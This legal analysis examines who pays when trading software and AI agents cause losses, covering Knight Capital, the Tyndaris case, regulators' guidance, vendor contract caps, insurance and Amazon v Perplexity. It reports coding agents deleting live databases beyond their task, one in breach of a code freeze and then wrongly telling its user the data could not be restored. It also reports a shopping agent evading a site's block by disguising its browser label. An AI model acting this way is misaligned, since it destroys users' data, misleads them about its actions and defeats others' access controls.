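The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when one of the firm's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. This episode might have been the most damaging evidence in a negligence claim, because it shows that the firm already knew what a software error could cost.

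Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its losses, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

The judges in *Quoine* struggled with the question of what the programmer had foreseen. The Market Access Rule avoids that question by requiring a broker to have reasonable controls that limit the damage when its software fails, even if the broker did not foresee how it would fail. That approach suits AI agents, whose mistakes are harder to predict. Suppose a broker's agent has to sell 50,000 shares for a client over a day. At noon it restarts, loses its record of the 30,000 shares it has already sold and starts again. A separate program that counts completed sales can block any sale beyond 50,000 shares without any information about why the agent sent the order.

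Such a check would miss some bad trades. For example, an order to sell an ordinary quantity of the wrong company's shares at the market price would pass every numerical limit. The client would then have to rely on the broker's contract or duty of care, and the dispute would be more like *Tyndaris*.

### The K1 trading system

Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed in 2017 to manage an account for an investor called VWM. According to *AI-powered investments* (2019), which the law firm Simmons & Simmons based on the parties' pleadings, VWM wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. Tyndaris was to base its investment decisions solely on signals from an AI system running on a supercomputer called K1. The system would also set stop-losses, which close a position once its losses reach a certain level. Tyndaris said it had tested K1 extensively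 on past market data and in live conditions.

Live trading began in December 2017, and the notional amount invested peaked at $2.5 billion. VWM lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, and demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading. Tyndaris sued in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

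The parties disagreed about how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it before marketing it, whether Tyndaris had the expertise to run it, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The trial was due in mid-2020, but no published judgment decides these questions, apparently because the parties settled. The case is therefore useful as an example of the claims that can arise, but it is not a precedent.

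### Misrepresentation, breach and lack of care

In England, an investor who claims misrepresentation must show that the manager made a false statement of fact that led the investor to sign. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the manager must then pay damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. VWM would therefore have had an easier task than Jake Moffatt, who had to show that Air Canada had been careless.

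The exact wording matters. "We traded live with this system for six months" is either true or false. "Extensive" testing is vaguer, but the description would be hard to defend if the only live test lasted one afternoon. A prediction that the system will make money is usually not a statement of fact, unless the manager did not believe it or implied having evidence for it.

If VWM had proved misrepresentation, it could in principle have recovered the whole $22 million, because it would presumably not have invested without the false statements. If Tyndaris had also won its claim for $3 million in fees, VWM would still have been owed a net $19 million.

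A claim for breach of the management agreement depends on what the manager promised to do, and it can succeed even if every statement made before signing was true. Suppose the agreement guaranteed that a stop-loss would close each position at a loss of $5 million, but the software never placed the order and the position lost $20 million. The manager would owe about $15 million, and the investor would not have to prove carelessness. If the manager had promised only to take reasonable care in running the system, the investor would have to prove it.

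A manager who has promised to follow a machine's signals may break that promise by overriding the system when it behaves oddly, even if the override is sensible, but may face a claim for lack of care if they leave it running. An agreement that gives the manager an express right to suspend trading would avoid this problem.

English law generally implies a term into a business's contract to supply a service that it will use reasonable care and skill. An investment manager is judged against what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same position. In the *Tyndaris* pleadings, the test was whether the firm had acted as a prudent professional discretionary manager, meaning one that makes investment decisions without asking the client each time.

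When software makes the decisions, a court would look mainly at how the manager chose and tested the system, what limits it set, whether it watched the results, and how quickly it could stop trading. The court should judge this without hindsight, so for the loss of 14 February it would have mattered most what Tyndaris knew or should have known on the 13th.

Simmons & Simmons suggest that an AI system may need more testing than conventional trading software because programmers have not fixed all of its behaviour in advance. They add that clients could hold a manager responsible even if the manager bought the system from someone else. The manager might argue that the AI's independent decision broke the chain of causation between the manager's conduct and the loss, but Simmons & Simmons think this is unlikely to persuade a court in the short term. That seems right where the client hired the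 manager to trade through the system, since everybody expected the system to make trading decisions.

A loss alone proves none of these three claims. VWM's loss was less than 1% of the peak notional amount. Even a good system that makes money on 55% of days will lose on about 112 of the 250 trading days in a year. A loss does not show that the manager was careless or that an earlier statement about testing was false, and it breaches the agreement only if the manager guaranteed a result. Nor does a profitable year show that the software was tested and the necessary limits were in place.

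A loss can still be evidence. If the manager's test results showed that the system had never lost more than $2 million in a day, and it then lost $20 million in its third month, a court would want to see the test records. The loss might have an innocent explanation, such as an unusual market. But the records might also show that the manager tested the system on the same data used to build it, which makes almost any strategy look good.

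### What regulators expect of firms that use agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the report's section on AI, *GenAI*, FINRA warned that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" and that people may find it hard to trace how an agent reached a result after many steps.

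In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, repeated these warnings in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He listed the kinds of agent that member firms were beginning to explore, including "trade execution agents" that devise strategies and carry out transactions. He stated that the note creates no new legal requirements.

FINRA's Rule 3110 is binding and requires every member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so a firm must still supervise a task it gives to software. If a broker lets an agent rebalance clients' accounts, its written procedures should specify who reviews the agent's trades, how often, and who can switch it off. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) warn firms against a "set-it-and-forget-it mindset" and infer from the report that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or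 adapted quality testing.

Rule 3110 requires a reasonable system, so a firm that tested its agent, limited what it could do and checked its logs has probably not broken the rule merely because the agent made one bad trade. But a firm might break the rule before anything goes wrong if it gives the agent every permission and never looks at the logs.

FINRA's advice became more specific in its 2027 report. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that the suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. Taken literally, this last suggestion would rule out the trade execution agents in Ruppert's list. Brokers don't have to follow these suggestions, but one that ignores them will need a good reason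 for doing so when an agent makes a bad trade.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for agentic AI on 24 November 2026. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm must understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. A business whose agent carries out regulated activities is not exempt from authorisation just because it is called a technology provider.

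The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A broker that asks for and is told an agent's limits would be in a weak position if the agent exceeded them, as would a linen wholesaler that knew of the hotel's limit.

### Using a regulatory breach in a private claim

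A regulator can punish a firm without giving anyone else a right to compensation. Knight paid its $12 million penalty to the US Treasury. The Market Access Rule does not expressly let investors sue, and American courts have generally refused to let customers sue merely because a broker broke a FINRA rule. A customer must normally bring a recognised claim, such as breach of contract or negligence, and use the rule to support it.

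A court or arbitrator may treat the rule as evidence of what a careful broker would do, although compliance does not always prove that the broker was careful. If the customer's contract requires the broker to follow the rule, breaking it may also breach the contract. Firms must also keep written procedures and records, so the customer's lawyers know what documents to ask for.

A private claimant could not simply use the SEC's order against Knight as proof of carelessness. Knight settled "without admitting or denying the findings" and agreed to them only for proceedings involving the SEC. American rules of evidence also restrict the use of settlements to prove liability. The claimant would need the underlying evidence, such as the 97 emails and the records of the installation.

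Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a "private person" sue for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules. An individual saver usually qualifies, but a company that loses money in the course of business does not, so an investor like VWM would probably have had to rely on other claims. Individuals cannot use section 138D to sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general requirement that firms work towards good outcomes for retail customers. They can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to court that decides what is fair and reasonable.

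Claimants without a statutory right to sue cannot always succeed in negligence instead. In *Green and Rowley v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2013), the English Court of Appeal declined to hold that a bank owed its customers a duty of care matching its regulatory duties. Regulatory rules may show how carefully a professional should act where a duty of care already exists, but they do not necessarily create that duty.

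The breach must also have caused the loss. Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the Market Access Rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC treated this drafting error as a violation, but correcting the wording would not have stopped any orders. The missing check on the router's orders is a far better basis for a claim, because a working check could have stopped the trading.

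Even that would not help a bystander much. Suppose an investor paid $22 each for 1,000 shares during those 45 minutes, and they would have cost $20 each without Knight's orders. She overpaid by $2,000, but she had no contract with Knight, and a negligence claim would probably fail because her loss is purely economic. The person who sold to her gained the same $2,000 from Knight's error and can almost certainly keep it.

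## Coding agents that deleted company databases

A company whose AI agent destroys its records usually has a contract with the agent's vendor that it can sue under, unlike the investor who overpaid because of Knight's orders. How much the company can recover depends mainly on the vendor's terms. Coding agents, which write, test and run programs, provide the clearest examples because developers often run them on machines that also hold the passwords to live systems.

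### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).) PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

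On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the Railway account.

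The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the database. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails, and he also contacted lawyers.

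Railway restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered it within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane. Railway had kept "disaster backups" at another site. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the recovery appeared complete and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly. If PocketOS sued, it could therefore claim for a weekend of disruption, staff time and anything it had to pay its customers, but not for three months of lost records.

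### Replit's agent and the code freeze

A similar accident nine months earlier involved a clearer instruction. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

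Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. SFist (2025) reports that he offered Lemkin a refund. A refund of subscription fees is far less than compensation for a lost database, so a customer with a substantial loss should check whether accepting a refund settles the whole claim.

Lemkin would have had an easier case than Crane. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Replit also supplied both the agent and the platform it worked on, so he had one obvious defendant. Crane had not told Cursor to leave Railway's volumes alone, because he had no reason to think it would touch them. His loss also involved products from three companies, each of which could blame the others.

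### What each party contributed

The agent chose to delete the volume, though nobody had asked it to. Its token allowed the deletion, but the agent had no authority to carry it out. In Railway's reply to the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

Crane published the agent's explanation, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had "violated every principle" it was given. A model's account of itself is weaker evidence than the tool call, which Crane and Railway both published. Such an account can be fluent and wrong, as when Replit's agent told Lemkin that his data was gone.

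Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that nobody could restrict one to a single environment. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and one environment, but concedes that Railway's screens did not make the choice obvious. Railway seems to be right, but a token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have needed access to the live environment, and might still have been able to delete the volume there. Of the token types Abdelwahab describes, only one, meant for outside apps, restricts which operations a program can perform.

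Railway's deletion function is harder to defend. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its dashboard, but no time if a program sent the same command. Cooper told ABC News that the agent had used an old route into the system that lacked the delay. Railway has since added the delay there. In a US federal court, PocketOS could not use that change to prove Railway was negligent, because the rules of evidence exclude later safety improvements for that purpose to avoid discouraging companies from making them. But PocketOS could point out that the dashboard already had the delay in April, which shows that Railway knew how to prevent the harm.

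PocketOS was partly responsible for the loss of its backups. Crane complains that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, but he also quotes the line in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A company whose customers cannot operate without its database should keep a recent copy with another provider. Doing so could have limited PocketOS's loss to a few hours of bookings.

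These contributions matter most in a negligence claim. Under Texas law, for example, a jury divides responsibility among everyone who caused the harm, and a claimant who is more than half responsible recovers nothing. That rule normally doesn't apply to a claim for breach of contract, which is one reason to consider a contract claim first.

### What Anysphere promises its customers

Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* is for business customers, and its *Terms of Service* apply to users whose company has no such agreement. Crane does not say which of the two PocketOS had. The versions compared here date from autumn 2026, and those in force in April may have differed.

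| | Master Services Agreement | Terms of Service |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Works substantially as the documentation describes | None; supplied "as is" |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 6 months, or $100 if greater |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, and some breaches by the customer | None stated |
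| Lost data | Excluded, even if the loss is direct | Not mentioned in the exclusion of damages |
| Risk of running code without review | Customer | Customer |
| Law and courts | Texas | Texas |

A business customer's best claim is probably that the product did not work as documented. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" commands that would alter or destroy live systems. Anysphere would reply that "can stop" does not mean "will always stop", and that it promised only substantial performance. The customer would need to show that the guardrails were switched on and that the documentation described them as covering this kind of command. Crane also relies on Cursor's blog, which recommends human approval for sensitive operations, but a blog post may not count as documentation, which Anysphere defines as manuals, guides and technical documents.

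In England the customer could add a claim that Anysphere had broken the implied duty of reasonable care and skill, the same duty that an investment manager owes. One bad command would not prove a breach, but Crane also reports that, after an agent ignored an order to run nothing, a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 that Plan Mode had "a critical bug". Plan Mode is meant to stop the agent from making changes until the user approves them. A vendor that knows its product ignores such orders should fix it or warn customers. The bug would support PocketOS's claim only if a similar fault caused its loss, and Crane does not say he was using Plan Mode.

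Texas law, which Anysphere has chosen, is less generous. Texas courts imply a warranty of good workmanship mainly in contracts to repair or modify physical goods. Anysphere also disclaims every implied warranty, and it does so in capital letters because American law generally requires such disclaimers to be conspicuous.

Two other clauses could weaken a customer's claim. A customer that enables the feature that runs code without review accepts "all risks", expressly including data loss. This clause could defeat the claim entirely, because when an agent is able to delete a database in nine seconds, its user has usually stopped approving each command. The customer could reply that it turned approvals off because Anysphere advertised guardrails for that situation. The business terms also make customers responsible for backing up "Customer Data", but define this as material that customers submit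 to Anysphere's service, which may not include a database on Railway's servers.

### A $500,000 loss under a $24,000 cap

Suppose a Texas company that runs appointment software for dentists pays Anysphere $2,000 a month under the business terms. The coding agent deletes the company's live database, and no backup survives. The company's losses total $500,000: $210,000 in lost profits, $170,000 to reconstruct the records, $90,000 in compensation to dentists, and $30,000 for engineers to investigate the failure and secure the company's systems.

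The cap is $24,000, twelve months' fees, so the company bears at least $476,000 even if it proves that Anysphere broke the contract. It could recover less than the cap because Anysphere separately excludes lost profits, lost data and consequential losses, meaning losses that result from the customer's particular circumstances and not directly from the breach. The lost profits are clearly excluded, the cost of reconstructing the records probably counts as loss of data, and Anysphere would argue that the payments to dentists are consequential. If all of these are excluded, only the engineers' $30,000 remains, which the cap reduces to $24,000. If the engineers had cost $8,000, the company would recover $8,000.

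Proving gross negligence would barely improve this result. In Texas, the company would generally have to show that the defendant knew of an extreme risk and went ahead with conscious indifference to it. Anysphere's exception for gross negligence removes the cap but leaves in place the clause that excludes lost data and profits. If a court applies the words as written, the company would recover $30,000, which is $6,000 more than without that proof.

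| How the court treats the terms | Most the company can recover |
|---|---|
| Enforces the clause on running code without review | $0 |
| Enforces the exclusions and the cap | $24,000 |
| Enforces the exclusions but lifts the cap for gross negligence | $30,000 |
| Refuses to enforce any of them | $500,000, less whatever the company could reasonably have avoided |

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss, usually from a third party's claim. In its business terms, Anysphere indemnifies customers against claims that its product infringes intellectual property, such as copyright in code the agent has reproduced. It offers no indemnity for deleted data, so if a dentist sues the appointment company, the company must pay for its own defence.

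The customer indemnifies Anysphere against third-party claims related to any use of the service that breaks the agreement. The liability cap does not apply to this indemnity, or to breaches of Anysphere's restrictions on use, one of which prohibits sending it data covered by special rules, such as health records or payment-card details. A company that connects an agent to a database of dental patients could easily send Anysphere such data by accident. The company's liability to Anysphere would then be unlimited, while Anysphere's liability is capped at $24,000.

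It is unclear whether these terms protect Anthropic. Anysphere disclaims warranties for itself and its model suppliers, but its liability cap protects only the contracting parties and their affiliates, which now include SpaceX's AI business. Another clause gives no one else any rights under the agreement. A customer could therefore argue that Anthropic cannot rely on the cap. This argument would matter only if the customer could sue Anthropic, and a negligence claim for pure economic loss would rarely succeed.

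### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

English courts can strike out an unfair limit on liability, even in a contract between businesses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that deals on its own written standard terms can limit its liability for breach only as far as is reasonable. The court judges reasonableness as of the date of the contract and considers the parties' bargaining power, the resources of the party relying on the limit and whether that party could have insured itself.

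In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 but had £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the cap was unreasonable. Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the same court upheld a cap of about £104,600, the price of the computer system, against a claim for about £5.5 million. Both parties were experienced businesses that had negotiated the deal.

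The appointment company's contract has features of both cases. The company could not negotiate, and the vendor is much richer, as in *St Albans*. But the company paid a low price for a tool it could use in thousands of ways, and it could have protected itself with backups at little cost. An English court would probably accept some cap tied to fees. Anysphere would find it harder to justify excluding liability for all data loss, however careless it had been, because it sells the product for work on customers' systems.

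However, an English customer might be unable to make that argument. When a contract specifies foreign law, the Act normally applies only if the vendor imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade the Act. That would be difficult to show when the vendor's owner is based in Texas.

Consumers in the UK have better protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot exclude its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, or limit its liability to less than the price paid. The Act also gives consumers a remedy if digital content damages their device or other files and the trader could have prevented this with reasonable care. A contract that chooses Texas law generally cannot remove these rights if it has a close connection with the UK.

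Texas courts are more willing to hold businesses to what they signed. In *Bombardier Aerospace v. SPEP Aircraft Holdings* (2019), the state's Supreme Court enforced a clause that barred punitive damages even though a jury had found fraud. But in *Zachry Construction v. Port of Houston Authority* (2014), it refused to let a port use a contract term to avoid liability for deliberately obstructing a builder. A vendor that knowingly sold an agent with disabled guardrails might lose its contractual protection under that reasoning. Texas courts have disagreed about whether a party can exclude liability for gross negligence in advance, while New York's highest court has held that it cannot.

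False advertising may also let the customer get around the terms. Anysphere states that its written agreement replaces all earlier representations, but the Texas Supreme Court held in *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011) that such a standard clause does not by itself prevent a claim that fraud induced the contract. The customer must prove that the vendor knew its statement was false or made it recklessly. Vendors in this market often exaggerate safety. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own connection for AI agents offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". An agent can still do serious harm with predefined tools, and a customer who relied on that statement would have good reason to cite it in a fraud claim.

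### The EU Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive will give European consumers a claim that vendors cannot exclude by contract. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers both installed and online software, except free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court may consider the product's ability to learn after release.

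Claimants will also get help with evidence, which they would need to sue the maker of an AI model. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, and presumes the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

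PocketOS would gain nothing from any of this because it is a company. Even individuals cannot claim for data used professionally. This exclusion is stricter than the one for other property, because it covers a file used for both work and leisure, whereas someone can still claim for a damaged laptop used for both.

Suppose a freelance photographer in Lyon buys a desktop agent in 2027 and asks it to tidy her hard drive. Because of a defect, it deletes her family photographs and a folder of wedding pictures for clients. A recovery firm charges €900 to restore each set. Under the Directive, she can claim €900 for the family photographs, even if the vendor's terms cap liability at $100. The Directive does not cover the wedding pictures, so she would have to claim for those under her contract or national law. If she had a free backup of the family photographs, she would probably recover nothing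 for them, because the loss would have cost her nothing.

The starting date may cause arguments about software that changes every week. The earlier directive still governs products placed on the market before that date, but the new one treats a substantially modified product as a new product. A user who subscribed in November 2026 could argue that a major update the following spring brought the agent under the new rules.

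### What insurance still covers

A business with a $500,000 loss and a $24,000 cap on the vendor's liability will probably recover more from its own insurance than from the vendor, but insurers have begun to limit that coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover injury, damage to physical property and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. The standard wording does not treat electronic data as physical property, so the policies rarely paid for deleted databases even before the change, and the new exclusions matter more to a company whose chatbot libels somebody.

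The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that is more worrying for software companies. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, and is meant for policies that include errors and omissions insurance, known in the UK as professional indemnity. This insurance normally pays when customers claim that a company's service failed, as the rental firms might have claimed against PocketOS. A software company that accepted the exclusion could lose cover for much of its ordinary work, since its staff probably use AI to write most of their code.

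A policy that does not mention AI generally covers a loss caused by an agent if it would cover the same loss caused by an employee or another program. Cyber insurance is the most useful kind for a deleted database because it commonly pays to restore data and replaces profits lost while systems are down. But some policies cover only losses from a security failure, such as a break-in, and an insurer could argue that an agent was not an intruder if the company installed it and it used the company's own token. Other policies also cover a "system failure", which can include accidental deletion. A company that uses coding agents needs this broader coverage. If its data is with a cloud provider, it should also check whether the policy covers failures on other companies' systems.

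Suppose the appointment company has a cyber policy that covers system failures, with a $25,000 deductible. Its lost profits, reconstruction costs and engineers' fees come to $410,000, so the insurer pays up to $385,000. It will pay somewhat less if the policy excludes the first eight or twelve hours of an outage, as many do. An errors and omissions policy with a $10,000 deductible could pay $80,000 of the dentists' $90,000. The company would bear about $35,000. But the errors and omissions policy may not cover the company's indemnity to Anysphere, because insurers often exclude liabilities that a policyholder accepted only by contract.

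An insurer that pays can usually take over the company's claim against the vendor, but the same $24,000 cap applies because the insurer's claim is no better than the company's was. Insurers therefore have good reason to ask which agents an applicant uses and what those agents can access. A company that answers falsely can lose its coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had allegedly misstated how it protected its logins, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A business risks the same result if it tells its insurer that a person approves every change to its live database while its developers let an agent run commands unattended.

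## Amazon v Perplexity and whose permission an agent needs

Unlike PocketOS's coding agent, which did something nobody had asked it to do, an agent can do exactly what its user wants on a website whose owner has forbidden it. Amazon has been suing the AI company Perplexity since November 2025 over a browser that shops in customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court held that Perplexity had probably not broken anti-hacking laws, because the users, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers.

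### How Comet shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent that the court called the Assistant. Suppose a teacher in Seattle has logged in to her Amazon account and types, "Buy a black cartridge for my printer, up to $40." The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the court's description in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). It might send a screenshot of the search results and be told to click the third one. Her browser then requests that page from Amazon, just as if she had clicked the result herself, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

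Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents could not use the store. On 19 August 2025 Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a label called a user-agent string. Comet sent the label for Google's Chrome, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a person.

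In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. It also complained that Comet did not offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its income from advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both companies may be right about each other's motives, but an owner's reason for keeping somebody out is irrelevant under the hacking laws.

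### The hacking laws and two earlier rulings

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information by doing so. Breaking it is a crime, and the victim can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists the elements Amazon had to prove, including a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

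California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else's computer to be accessed without permission. That wording could matter more to a developer that runs its own agents, as OpenAI did before the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

Courts applying the federal Act have rarely had to decide who accessed a computer, because the parties usually argue only about authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that brought people's social-media accounts together. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it kept using that access after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. A post on Eric Goldman's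 blog, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), sums up the cases since: "Log-in plus cease-and-desist has almost always been a CFAA violation."

The US Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that he was entitled to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It asked whether the gates were up or down, meaning whether a person can enter a system or a part of it. The sergeant could enter the database, so using it for an improper purpose did not breach the Act. The Court worried that a broader reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

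These two rulings support different conclusions about Comet. Under *Power Ventures*, the teacher's consent is not enough once Amazon has told Perplexity to stay out. *Van Buren* suggests that her password is enough to authorize access, and that Amazon's ban on AI agents only limits how she may use the site once logged in.

### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in the federal district court in San Francisco on 4 November 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026, relying on *Power Ventures*. She found "strong evidence" that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to the trade site Search Engine Land. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to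 destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

On 4 August, a unanimous three-judge Ninth Circuit panel set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith's opinion begins with the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, which can include a company. Smith reasoned that the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person, so the one accessing Amazon must be either Perplexity or the user.

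The panel chose between them using the definition of access in *Van Buren*, which is entering a computer system or a part of one. The user's browser exchanged information with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and returned instructions. The panel concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which American courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, a customer who asked it to buy a printer cartridge might be guilty of helping. The judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

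The claim under California law failed for the same reason. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the panel accepted that the state law defines access more broadly, but thought it still concerned whoever gains or causes access. This is the least satisfying part of the opinion, because Perplexity's servers decide which link the browser opens next, and that sounds a lot like causing access in the ordinary sense.

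Amazon also had weak evidence that it urgently needed an injunction. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for litigation, notes that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks Amazon alleged. The panel wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

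The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not decide whether Amazon's refusal would have made the access unauthorised, or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The panel also left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained access.

### Whose tool the Assistant is

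Calling the Assistant a tool does not establish whose tool it is. Mike Masnick makes a related point in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* by recalling Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled much of the early internet. A court convicted Morris under the Act even though his program, like the Assistant, was not a person. Masnick distinguishes the two cases because nobody else was involved in Morris's, whereas Comet's user asks for the purchase. That explains why the user is responsible for the access, but not why Perplexity isn't responsible too.

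Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. It compared the users to intermediaries between the two companies, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. Perplexity answered that someone who shops with Apple's Safari browser does not turn Apple into a visitor to Amazon. That comparison understates Perplexity's role. Safari may fill in an address, but Apple does not look at the page and decide which cartridge to buy. But Perplexity makes that decision only because the teacher asked for a cartridge, and the cartridge goes to her.

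The panel decided the issue based on which computer contacted Amazon. It used the same fact to distinguish *Power Ventures*, where the judges had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. It also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

| Software | What contacts the website | Position under the CFAA |
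|---|---|---|
| Power's social-media site | Power's own systems | Power liable once Facebook told it to stop |
| BrandTotal's extension, collecting data passively | The user's browser | No access by BrandTotal |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity's servers | Probably no access by Perplexity |
| An agent in its provider's data centre | The provider's computers | Undecided |

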